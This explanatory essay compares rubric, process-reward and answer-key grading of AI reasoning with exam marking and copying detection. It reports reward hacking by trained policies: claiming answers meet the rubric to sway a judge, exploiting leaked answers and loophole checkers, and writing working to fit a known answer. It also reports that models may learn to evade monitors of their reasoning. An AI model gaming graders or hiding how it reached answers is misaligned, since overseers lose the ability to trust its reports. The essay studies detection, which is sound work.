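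By step 600, a search for phrases of this kind flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers. The researchers had the same judge grade those answers again, this time with an instruction not to give credit just because an answer claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another policy, which had learned from a larger model's feedback on its own answers before the rubric training, rarely made such claims, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

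One added instruction was therefore enough to expose a trick that the researchers already knew about. For their final comparisons, they also required a different judge to quote the text that met each content criterion, then checked that the quotation was in the answer. This check would catch credit given for missing text, but it can't show that the quoted statement is true. Because the researchers did not use these quotations in the training reward, the experiment also doesn't show whether a policy would learn to get around the check.

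Fan and Yoon used evidence checks in training. Their judge gave each criterion three scores and counted only the lowest: whether the answer met it, whether the required content was there, and whether the answer and other permitted evidence supported it. A policy trained without these checks and a related one on the whole answer scored 1.2 points lower on the hard version of HealthBench and 2.6 points lower on a test about dental X-rays. The checks probably help, but these effects are small and come from single training runs.

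### Changing the rubric as the policy learns

Fan and Yoon also revised the rubric during training. For example, the criterion "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location." Their method accepts such a change only if it brings the judge closer to a panel's verdicts on separate answers and a check finds that the requirement is still the same. The method also gives more weight to the types of criteria the policy fails most often.

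On the hard HealthBench questions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.0% with the full method, compared with 10.6% after ordinary training with a fixed rubric. Removing the method's changes to the rubric's wording and weights lowered the score by 3.2 points. However, a different training algorithm scored 13.3% without these changes, so revising the rubric was not the only way to get this improvement.

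The researchers then trained a new policy with the final version of the rubric, which they did not revise further. It scored 9.0%, barely more than the untrained model's 8.8% and less than the policy trained on the original rubric. The revisions seem to have suited the mistakes of one policy at one stage, and may not have improved the rubric in general. They also had to preserve the original requirements, so they could not add one that the rubric's author had forgotten.

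### Penalties and a separate overall judgement

The most direct fix for a one-sided rubric is to take points off for faults. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this but did not do so. Fan and Yoon multiplied the rubric score by a factor between 0.5 and 1 that depended on the answer's relevance, coherence and concision. Every version they compared included this factor, so its effect remains unknown.

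ETS has more experience with such checks. It gave e-rater filters for problems such as excessive repetition and irrelevant content, which caught 96% of the essays that human markers scored 0 on one type of GRE question and 93% on the other. The limit on length worked less well. Many of the essays it flagged as too long were 800 to 1,000 words, and human markers gave top marks to 35% of these on one question type and 74% on the other. Wendler and Bridgeman report that ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words. A simple penalty for long answers could likewise teach a policy to leave out useful content.

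A separate overall judgement can catch faults that the rubric doesn't list. Mahmoud and colleagues used one as a check in their experiment and found that higher rubric scores came with longer and less accurate answers. Using it as a reward would be riskier, because the policy could then learn to exploit it too. A developer might do better to use it only to decide when to stop training, as ETS used e-rater to decide which essays needed another reader.

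### Why a policy finds more tricks than a candidate

Candidates usually can't see the mark scheme before an exam, and the policies in these experiments couldn't see the rubrics either. But when Mahmoud and colleagues showed the untrained model the medical rubrics, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75, twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without them.

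A policy instead gets practice with immediate scores. This policy wrote 16 answers to each question on each of five passes through the training set, which makes 80 graded answers per question, or about a million across the 12,519 medical questions. An exam candidate may sit a few papers and receive a total for each, with little information about what a different answer would have scored.

An exam candidate has to notice a trick for gaining marks and decide to use it, but training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not anyone has noticed why they scored well. Suppose a trick appears in 1% of a model's answers, and each training step raises its odds by 5%. After 100 steps, it would appear in about 57% of answers.

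The ETS experiment is better evidence about which tricks can work than about how often they will appear, because its writers knew how the program scored essays and, unlike most candidates, were trying to fool it. But a developer has to assume that a policy may find such tricks even if it is never told how the judge works.

Schools preparing pupils for the same exam over many years are a closer comparison. Teachers can study past papers and mark schemes, see which methods raise results and pass them on. But they get only one set of results a year, and the exam board normally sets new questions each time. The policy answered the same questions under the same rubrics five times in about a day and a half.

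## Does written working expose copying?

Copying is another way to earn marks without knowing the subject. A copied answer can earn full marks when it is checked only against an answer key, but an examiner who reads the working may notice that two scripts share an odd mistake. Developers who score reasoning steps similarly hope that a model's written reasoning will reveal when it has taken an answer from its training data or from a hint in the prompt.

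### Matching answers

Most research on detecting copying concerns multiple-choice exams. Two well-prepared candidates will agree on most questions because both are right, so shared right answers are weak evidence of copying. Shared wrong answers are stronger evidence, since candidates who don't know an answer can go wrong in several ways.

Holland (1996) set out the theory of ETS's K-index in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*. The index ignores right answers. *Holland K Index and K Variants for Forensics* explains that the calculation starts from the questions the suspected source got wrong, and gives the chance that an honest candidate would match at least as many of those wrong answers as the suspected copier did. Suppose the source got ten questions wrong, and an honest candidate has a 20% chance of giving the same wrong answer to each. The chance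 of six or more matches is about 0.6%. If the source got only two wrong, the chance of matching both is 4%, which is too high to justify suspicion.

The index is therefore weakest against someone who copies from the best candidate in the room. Lewis and Thayer (1998), in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*, point out that it can't detect copying from a source with no errors, and conclude that it often misses substantial copying even when the source made many errors.

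James Wollack's omega, from 1997, uses every question. A statistical model estimates π, the chance that the suspected copier would have chosen the source's answer without copying. Adding up π across the questions gives the expected number of matches. If M is the observed number, then

ω = (M − Σπ) / √Σπ(1 − π).

With 40 questions and a match probability of 0.5 on each, the expected number of matches is 20 and the standard deviation is √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.16. A pair with 30 matches has an omega of (30 − 20) / 3.16, which is also 3.16. About one honest pair in a thousand would match on 30 or more questions.

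Omega still gives more weight to unlikely matches. A strong candidate might have a 90% chance of choosing the right answer to an easy question, so matching the source there adds 0.1 to the numerator. Matching on a wrong answer that such a candidate would choose 5% of the time adds 0.95.

### False accusations and missed copiers

Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, tested several indices on 12 national exams for Colombian schoolchildren. For each exam they took 100,000 pairs of candidates who sat in different rooms and so couldn't have copied from each other. They set the indices to flag one honest pair in a thousand. The best version of the omega index flagged between 0.52 and 1.07 pairs per thousand, depending on the exam.

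The researchers then simulated copying by overwriting some of one candidate's answers with the other's. This version of omega caught more copiers than the other indices that kept false accusations near the intended rate. In an earlier simulation, omega also caught more copiers than the K-index in groups of 100 and 500 candidates (Sotaridona and Meijer, 2002, *Statistical properties of the K-index for detecting answer copying*).

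But a strict threshold lets many copiers through. In the example with 40 questions, suppose an examiner investigates pairs with at least 30 matches. A candidate who copies eight answers will reach 30 matches only about 3% of the time, compared with 27% for one who copies 16 and 90% for one who copies 24.

A flag doesn't prove copying either, partly because an exam contains so many pairs of candidates. A class of 250 has 31,125 pairs, so an index that wrongly flagged one honest pair in a thousand would flag about 31 of them. If one pair in a thousand had copied and the index detected half of those, only about a third of the flagged pairs would have copied. Romero and colleagues add that candidates with similar schooling may answer alike, and that the model used to calculate the probabilities may be wrong.

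Colombia's exam authority therefore uses the index to flag rooms rather than to punish individuals. If more than 60% of the candidates in a room are under suspicion, everyone there must retake the exam under closer supervision. In most of the exams, government-supervised rooms had fewer suspicious pairs than rooms that schools supervised themselves. That suggests the index detects real copying, although schools don't seem to have been assigned to the two groups fully at random.

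### What written answers add

Two written solutions can share an unusual error in more places than two final answers can. Suppose two candidates both answer 12 to the rectangle question. Their working may show that both made the sign slip, but honest candidates often make that slip. If both also write the area as 42 in one line and 24 in the next, coincidence is a much less plausible explanation.

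Yan, Li and Biggin (2024), in *Question-Score Identity Detection (Q-SID)*, used written answers to test a statistical method for detecting collusion. They studied 263 students who had taken two unsupervised online exams in a course at the University of California, Berkeley. They read answers and identified 50 students who had colluded and 52 who had not. But the method uses only the mark for each question, and flags students whose marks match one classmate's far more often than they match the typical classmate's. One student's marks matched one classmate's on 61 of 69 questions and another's on 65, and all three confessed.

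The method flagged 46 students, including 44 of the 50 known colluders. Nobody had examined the answers of the other two flagged students. In supervised exams it flagged at most 0.56% of students, and 0.04% at its strictest setting. But it needs long exams. When the researchers kept only 20 questions from one exam, it found about 10% of the colluders.

The success rate on the full exams is probably overstated too. Yan and colleagues set their thresholds using the same two exams, and they had read answers only from students whose marks were similar to someone else's, so the 50 may not include colluders whose marks differed.

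Software can also compare the text itself. In *Applying Text Analysis for Detecting Academic Misconduct on a Statistics Exam*, Whitaker (2025) describes a case that began when an instructor saw "showcase" used oddly in four of 32 students' answers. Whitaker worried that the word might only reflect where the students had learned English, so he compared whole answers using Levenshtein similarity. To calculate it, he divided the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other by the length of the longer answer, then subtracted the result from 1.

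The comparison identified a fifth student. The first of the five to finish the exam admitted sharing photos of the answers. Whitaker then compared more than 250 students' answers to one question, over 30,000 pairs in all, and flagged any pair that scored above 0.70. Besides the original five, this identified two separate pairs and a group of ten students, who confirmed that they had worked together.

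Whitaker cleared both pairs. One pair had followed an example their instructor gave in class. The other pair took turns going to class because of work and family commitments, so they had shared notes, which the exam allowed them to use. The similarity scores did not show either explanation.

Shared teaching is an even bigger problem in mathematics, where a standard method makes honest scripts look alike. Two candidates who solve the rectangle question correctly may write exactly the same four lines. A small change in the text can also greatly change the mathematics. The correct equation x² − 10x + 24 = 0 and the version with the sign slip differ by one character in 17, so their similarity is 94%.

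One remedy is to measure how similar honest answers normally are. Langerbein, Massing and colleagues (2023) used a supervised group for this in *A Data Mining Approach for Detecting Collusion in Unproctored Online Exams*, though they compared records of students' activity during the exam rather than what they wrote. Another is to have experts make the final check, as ETS does for the TOEFL, an English test. Its system uses several similarity measures to find essays that candidates may have copied from prepared texts, and the experts then review those essays (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2024, *AutoESD*).

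These checks work best when the copier changes little. The students in Whitaker's case retyped answers from photographs, which left small differences in spelling and punctuation. He notes that a thesaurus or an AI model would make copying harder to detect this way. Paraphrasing hides the source's wording but may leave the structure of an unusual argument intact.

In March 2026, a class at Brown University averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home economics exam. Dozens of students, according to Fortune (2026), had proved one result with the same convoluted argument by contradiction, although the standard proof is short and direct. The professor, Roberto Serrano, found that ChatGPT gave the same argument. Because the suspicious proof reached the right conclusion, checking only the conclusion against an answer key could not have distinguished it from the standard one.

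Serrano also told The Brown Daily Herald (2026) that students who often studied together had lost points on the same questions. That pattern suggests they had worked together, while the shared proof suggests a common outside source. But neither shows how a particular student got the proof. For example, one student could have asked ChatGPT and passed the result to others.

In *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, Topaz and Bahl (2026) analysed the marks of the 59 students who stayed to the end of the course. The students averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the supervised final, and the correlation between the two marks was only 0.06. The researchers would have expected about 0.4 to 0.7 if both exams had measured the same proficiency without outside help. But a final that tested different material could also explain the low correlation, so the marks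 don't show which students used AI, if any did.

### Errors that models share

Models can share errors when they answer questions, just as they can when they judge essays. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

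One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. An exam statistician would investigate such a pair.

The 33% baseline is too low for most questions, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If models that get a question wrong choose the three wrong options 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, two independent models that both get it wrong will choose the same option 66% of the time.

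Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. They compared 38 models on ten sets of questions and answered the baseline problem by using the other 36 models to estimate h, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. Their measure of agreement is the share of cases with at least one wrong answer in which both models gave the same wrong answer. If the two models' error rates are p and q, the share expected by chance is

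h × pq / (p + q − pq).

Suppose both models are wrong 40% of the time and h is 0.6. The expected share is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If the observed share is 0.27, the same correction as in Cohen's kappa gives (0.27 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.14.

The researchers also compared the models' writing by compressing their answers to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts, since two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They adjusted for how often each character appeared. The average kappa was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar. After they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the relationship was modest but in the same direction on all ten sets of questions. Written text therefore contains some information about which models will make the same mistakes, but far too little to identify a source.

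A positive kappa also doesn't mean that one model copied another. The formula assumes that models are wrong on the same questions only by chance, but most models get hard questions wrong. If the two models in the example made all their errors on the same 40% of questions, the observed share would be 0.6 and kappa would be 0.53, even if they chose among the wrong answers independently. The baseline can also hide shared errors, because the 36 models used to estimate it may have learned the same mistakes.

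*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises another possibility, that the question itself is faulty. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of 46 hard science questions wrong. If an answer key contains an error, models that reason correctly will share a "wrong" answer.

Some models learn directly from another model's written solutions, a method called distillation. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) proposes a way to trace a distilled model's output to the models it learned from. But *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that similarity between outputs isn't always a reliable test of whether two models are related.

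### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) looked in a model's reasoning for a sign that it had used a leaked answer. Comparing models doesn't help a developer who wants to know this about a single model. A model that already has the answer could stop reasoning early, whereas one working the problem out needs most of its reasoning before it can answer.

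To test this, they trained models on problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version of the mathematics training, the prompt included the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. For programming, either the prompt included the solution or the checker accepted any program containing the word "else".

Their method, TRACE, cuts a model's reasoning at several points, as Yu and colleagues did, and makes the model answer immediately each time. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each point and averaged their rewards. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of reasoning kept. Suppose they cut at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. An honest solution might get average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, while one that uses the hint gets 0.8 and then 1 at every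 later cut. The area is roughly the mean of these rewards, which is 0.32 for the honest solution and 0.96 for the one that uses the hint. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the model's average before training.

The researchers compared TRACE with a larger language model that checked the full reasoning for signs of cheating. They measured both with F1, which combines the share of cheating responses caught with the share of flags that were correct. A method that catches 60% of the cheating and is right about 60% of its flags has an F1 of 0.6. The results below are for a 3-billion-parameter model whose training prompts contained answers.

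| Task | TRACE | Language model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Nearly 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Programming | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

TRACE also worked when only about a quarter of the mathematics problems contained a hint, with an F1 above 0.8. In that setting, the researchers sorted responses into two groups by their scores and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model correctly identified the answer hidden in the problem ID.

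The experiments used artificial loopholes and fairly small models, so the results may not carry over to subtler leaks. A model may reach an answer early without cheating, because the problem is easy for it or because it has worked out the answer and kept writing. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on multiple-choice questions relied less on their reasoning, probably because they could guess from the options. TRACE would presumably give a memorised answer a high score, since the model would have it from the start, but the experiments didn't test that. A high score can therefore show that most of the written reasoning was unnecessary without showing where the answer came from.

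### Working written to fit the answer

Sometimes the working shows that the answer was copied. One of the mathematics problems asked for the number of ways to arrange seven books, and the prompt contained the answer, 48. The model's working ended with 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, but that product is 96. Anyone checking the arithmetic would have marked the step wrong.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the hints with short calculations, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The model took longer to learn to use these hints, and had to write out the calculation to use them. The language model reading its reasoning was then much better at detecting when it had used a hint. Written working seems to expose a source best when using it takes visible steps.

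The programming results were so poor because the model had the whole solution and could write a convincing explanation of it. A candidate could do the same in the rectangle question after seeing a 6 on a neighbour's paper. The candidate can work out that the other side must be 4 and multiply out (x − 4)(x − 6) to get x² − 10x + 24, then write the lines in the usual order, starting with x(10 − x) = 24. Every line is correct, so an examiner would have no grounds to withhold any of the four marks.

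A process reward would also give that script credit. Writing a derivation around a known answer is often easier than finding the answer, so an examiner who gives marks for the working may be rewarding a plausible story about how the candidate solved the problem. This matters less for proofs, where everybody knows the conclusion from the start and working backwards is a normal technique.

Wang and colleagues expect that models would learn to evade TRACE if a developer used it as a penalty during training, since training against visible reasoning can teach concealment.

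A more direct check is to change the source and see whether the answer changes with it. To decide which responses counted as cheating, Wang and colleagues gave the model a wrong hint and checked whether it then failed. Exam boards can do something similar by giving neighbouring candidates different versions of a paper, so that a copied answer fits the neighbour's question rather than the candidate's own. To test for memorisation, a developer can change the numbers in a familiar problem. But a developer can change a leaked hint only after finding the leak.

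## What step-level grading costs

Marking the working takes time, whether a person or a language model does it. Wainer and Thissen (1993), in *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores*, compared written tests with multiple-choice tests of the same reliability. The written tests took 4 to 40 times as long to sit and cost hundreds to thousands of times as much to score.

Such a comparison has to work out how much longer the written test must be to match the other's reliability. If its reliability is r and the target is R, the standard Spearman–Brown formula says to multiply its length by

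k = R(1 − r) / [r(1 − R)].

Suppose an hour of multiple choice has a reliability of 0.9 and an hour of writing has 0.6. Candidates would have to write for six hours to reach 0.9. If a machine scores the multiple-choice sheet for one cent and people mark each hour of writing for $2, the written test costs $12 to score, or 1,200 times as much.

Ratios like these overstate the extra effort needed to read the working in mathematics. A candidate solving the rectangle question writes the same four lines whether the examiner reads all of them or only the last, so only the examiner spends more time.

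### Exams that computers help to mark

Automated scoring has brought the price down. Education Week's *Education Funding Report Roundup* (2014) describes a study of essay scoring in states that test 1.5 to 3 million students. Human scoring cost $1.51 to $2.08 per student, while machine scoring cost $0.41 to $0.86.

The savings from automated scoring depend on the number of responses, because developers usually have to train a scoring program separately for each question. According to the National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022), this training typically pays off only above about 30,000 responses per question. Scoring the state-level reading and mathematics tests in NAEP, the American survey of school attainment, cost about $8 per student. Officials expected automation to halve the cost of hand scoring, with people still marking 5% to 10% of the responses to automated questions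 as a check. That would save $1.25 million a year, after a $2.5 million investment that also covered work on putting the tests online.

The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that automated scoring would save Texas $15 million to $20 million a year and cut the number of temporary scorers from about 6,000 to under 2,000. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million responses in reading and language arts. People scored 28% of them: a random sample, plus responses that looked unusual or that the program scored with low confidence.

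On short answers in the random sample, the program matched the final human score 87.1% of the time, while two human readers matched each other 84.8% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the program, because experts had corrected some of the final scores. On one tenth-grade question, the program matched 79.5% of scores, compared with 84.1% for a second reader.

### Labelling steps by hand

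AI developers who want human step labels pay for every line. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI's paper on the step labels described earlier, reports that the full dataset, PRM800K, contains 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. OpenAI excluded labels used for quality control and those from tasks the labeller could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training. At 30 seconds per label, the full dataset would take about 9,000 hours to label. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) mentions another project that discarded 30% of its annotated solutions because labellers disagreed.

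Proofs need more expensive graders. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts mark about 1,300 proofs in university mathematics, which took more than 1,000 hours. That is roughly 45 minutes per proof, partly because two experts marked each one where possible. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) cites a rate of about $100 an hour for experts who wrote and checked hard science questions. At that rate, marking one proof would cost about $75 and the whole set about $100,000.

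Marking a whole proof right or wrong takes less time than grading each step. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), 13 people who had reached at least the final stages of selection for the International Mathematical Olympiad marked 5,062 proofs this way in four weeks. To save time, a second person marked only about 10% of the proofs. The two markers agreed on 90.4% of these, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time if their errors were independent.

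On the same assumption, marking every proof twice and sending disagreements to a third person would reduce the error rate to about 0.7%, but would take about 2.1 markings per proof instead of 1.1. Double-marking only a sample takes little extra work and measures the error rate, but it leaves most of the errors in place. The gain from marking everything twice would probably be smaller in practice, because two people can both miss a subtle fault.

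### Finishing the solution many times

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labeller with a model that completes a solution several times from a given step. A program then checks the answers. The step's soft score is the share of completions that reach the right answer. Its hard score is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise.

Labelling a ten-step solution with eight tries per step takes 80 completions. Completions from later steps are shorter, so the 80 contain about as much text as 36 full solutions. Labelling 75,000 solutions this way would take 6 million completions. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) gives 32 tries as an example, which would raise the 80 completions to 320. However, the developer only has to generate the labels once and can use them in several training runs.

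Eight completions give a rough soft score. If a step leads to the right answer half the time, the standard error is about 18 percentage points. More completions would make the soft score more precise, but they can make the hard score worse, because a step passes if any completion reaches the right answer. If each completion from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the step passes 57% of the time with eight completions and 97% of the time with 32.

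The score also depends on which model finishes the solution. After the sign slip in the rectangle question, a weak model would probably carry on to 12, but a stronger one might correct the slip and reach 6, so the wrong line would get credit. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies this as a source of inflated labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) used completions to label the steps in writing software tests, and people corrected 46 of 450 labels, or about 10%.

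*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of completions by searching for the first wrong step. The search starts halfway through the solution. If no completion from there reaches the correct answer, the error is probably in the first half. Otherwise, the search moves to the second half. A ten-step solution needs at most about four checks, or 32 completions, but the steps after the first error get no labels of their own.

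Other methods avoid most of the completions. In *SPARE* (2025), a model compares all the steps with a reference solution in a single pass. Its labels for GSM8K problems were right 87.5% of the time, compared with 87.3% for labels from completions. *SCOPE* (2025) used 5% as much computing as *Math-Shepherd*. Its PRM scored 54.4% on a test of whether it could find the first wrong step, while one trained on OpenAI's human labels scored 56.5%.

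### Counting verdicts

Once trained, a PRM can score all the steps of a solution in one pass, while a rubric judge has to give a verdict on every criterion. Yazdani and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 32 prompts for every training update. With 20 criteria per prompt, that would require 32 × 8 × 20 = 5,120 verdicts per update. The table compares this with other ways of scoring the same 256 solutions, assuming that each has ten steps.

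| Scoring method | Work for one training update |
|---|---|
| Answer key | 256 answer checks |
| Trained PRM | 256 readings, giving 2,560 step scores |
| Rubric with 20 criteria | 5,120 verdicts |
| Eight completions from each step | 20,480 completions |

A program can check the answers at a cost that *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) calls negligible. Asking a judge for all 20 verdicts on a solution in one request also reduces the cost, but Sunkavalli's audit found a weaker halo effect when each criterion had its own request.

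Judges that look things up are much more expensive. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimated that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to judge 32,768 samples in each of 300 updates would cost $344,064 in search fees alone. The project's own grader, which uses a model's internal features, cost about $3,818 in computing, about 90 times less. But the estimate doesn't account for the possibility that a judge with web search would give better rewards, so the model might need fewer samples.

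### What cheaper grading gives up

One way to reduce grading is to judge only the criteria likely to separate the current solutions. Yazdani and colleagues choose these criteria by their Fisher information. Judging half of the criteria cut requests by 49%, but each update took only 24% to 29% less time because the policy still needed just as long to write its solutions.

| Criteria judged in training | Share of available points the policy earned |
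|---|---|
| All | 75.2% |
| 80%, chosen by information | 74.9% |
| 50%, chosen by information | 73.9% |
| 50%, chosen at random | 73.2% |

Judging only 80% of the criteria therefore reduced performance very little, and choosing the best half recovered about a third of the performance lost with random selection. With only one training run per setting, chance could explain some of the differences.

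Developers can also use a smaller judge. With the official answer and a good rubric, Lin's two cheapest judges were about as reliable as the full panel of six (0.913 and 0.922). However, a policy may learn to exploit a weak judge, as Mahmoud and colleagues found.

Paying more for a grader can help when there is no official answer to check against. On 292 proofs from *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 matched the human markers' verdicts 89.3% of the time and cost $118, while Qwen3-235B matched them 81.8% of the time and cost less than $4. Training can close some of this gap. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 70.7% to 83.8% after training on the project's human labels, although its training and test proofs came from the same source, which may have inflated the result.

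Decision models are the cheapest graders. They return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language-model judges on 5,003 verdicts. Jev cost 6.3 cents and took 29 seconds for the whole set. When the language models judged one criterion at a time, they cost 29 to 325 times as much and took 30 to 220 times as long. At these prices, 300 training updates with 5,120 verdicts each would cost about $19 with Jev and between $560 and $6,300 with the language models.

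The loss of accuracy depended on the task. On chemistry exam answers that teaching assistants had marked, Jev was right 81.0% of the time and the Decider 80.3%, while the language models ranged from 76.1% to 79.2%. On learners' essays, Jev gave the same score as the human marker only 13.4% of the time, against 29.8% for the best language model and 47.1% for the Decider. Across 27 comparisons with the language models, each decision model did significantly worse in at most six.

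Using Jev for the easy verdicts and a language model for the uncertain ones saves money but adds little accuracy, because the two kinds of judge make the same mistakes. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models repeated its verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors had been independent. Even with the best possible rule for choosing which verdicts to pass to the language model, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

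Rao and Callison-Burch did not train a policy with these judges, so their results don't show how easily a policy could exploit a decision model. A decision model also outputs no reasoning that a developer could check. In *ScalePRM*, the PRM that generated explanations for its judgements produced a better policy than the one that didn't.

### Writing the rubrics

A rubric needs several criteria for each problem, where an answer key needs only one entry, and someone has to test those criteria on real solutions. For *QEDBENCH*, language models drafted and checked two rubrics for each of 272 problems, and experts then revised them repeatedly until they matched the experts' own standards. *The Open Proof Corpus* had four experienced judges mark about 300 proofs before its main marking began, partly to find unclear instructions.

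A developer has to repeat some of this work for new problems, and perhaps also when the policy changes. Fan and Yoon's revised rubric, for example, helped the policy they revised it for but not a new one.

### Valid methods that lose marks

A good solution can also lose marks if it doesn't follow the list of expected steps. The sides of the rectangle add up to 10, so a candidate could call them 5 + d and 5 − d. Then 25 − d² = 24, so d is 1 and the longer side is 6. A judge that looks for the roots 4 and 6 might withhold a mark, although this method is as sound as the standard one and shorter.

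An OCR examiner should give both methods equal marks, and Gonzalez and colleagues told their experts to give full credit to any logically complete proof. In Texas, anyone who thinks a response deserved a higher score can pay $50 for a rescore, which is refunded if the score goes up. Training has no such appeal. If the solution with d gets three marks and the others in its group get four, training makes the policy less likely to use that method, whereas scoring with an answer key would give them all the same reward.

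Automatic step labels have a similar problem. A sound step in an unusual method gets a low score if the model used to complete the solution can't continue from it.

Strict judges reject a lot of valid work. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compared a language-model judge with people on 600 proofs. The judge checked each proof eight times and accepted it only if it never found an error. Its false rejection rate was 18.1%, and its false acceptance rate was 8.7%. People accepted 68% of the proofs that the judge rejected for failing just one of the eight checks. The figures don't show how many of the rejected proofs used unexpected methods, but a model trained with this judge would be rewarded for avoiding whatever it tended to reject.

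### Longer solutions

Rewarding reasoning steps can also make solutions longer. After training, the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues studied wrote answers almost three times as long as before. The developer then pays to generate and judge the extra text during training, and users have to wait for it and read it.

Answer-only training can also lengthen solutions, as it did for R1-Zero, and step-level rewards don't always lengthen them. With Yazdani and colleagues' reward, which is based on item response theory, typical responses were 11% to 48% shorter than with ordinary rubric points, depending on the model.

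### What an answer key leaves for later

Checking only the answer avoids most of these costs during training, but bad reasoning can cause problems later, when someone relies on the model for a question with no known answer. Finding the bad reasoning then means paying for people or other models to read the working.

Suppose a model gives 100 right answers, ten of them based on bad reasoning. At $75 per solution, experts would charge $7,500 to read them all, or $750 per fault if they found all ten. A language model could read the solutions first for about 40 cents each, roughly GPT-5's price in *The Open Proof Corpus*. If it had the same error rates as Ren and colleagues' panel, it would flag about six of the ten bad solutions and 15 of the 90 sound ones. If experts then read only those 21, the total would be $1,615, or about $270 per fault found, but four faults would remain.

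Whether either check is worth the money depends on what a fault would cost. A fault in a homework answer might cost almost nothing, but an engineer who used a faulty derivation in a design could lose far more than $750.

A developer who trains on answers can get an earlier warning by having experts read the reasoning behind a random sample of right answers. If 10% of right answers rest on bad reasoning, a sample of 400 would estimate that share to within about three percentage points and would cost $30,000. But by then the policy may have learned to guess from the outcome reward, and the developer would have to pay for more training to correct it.
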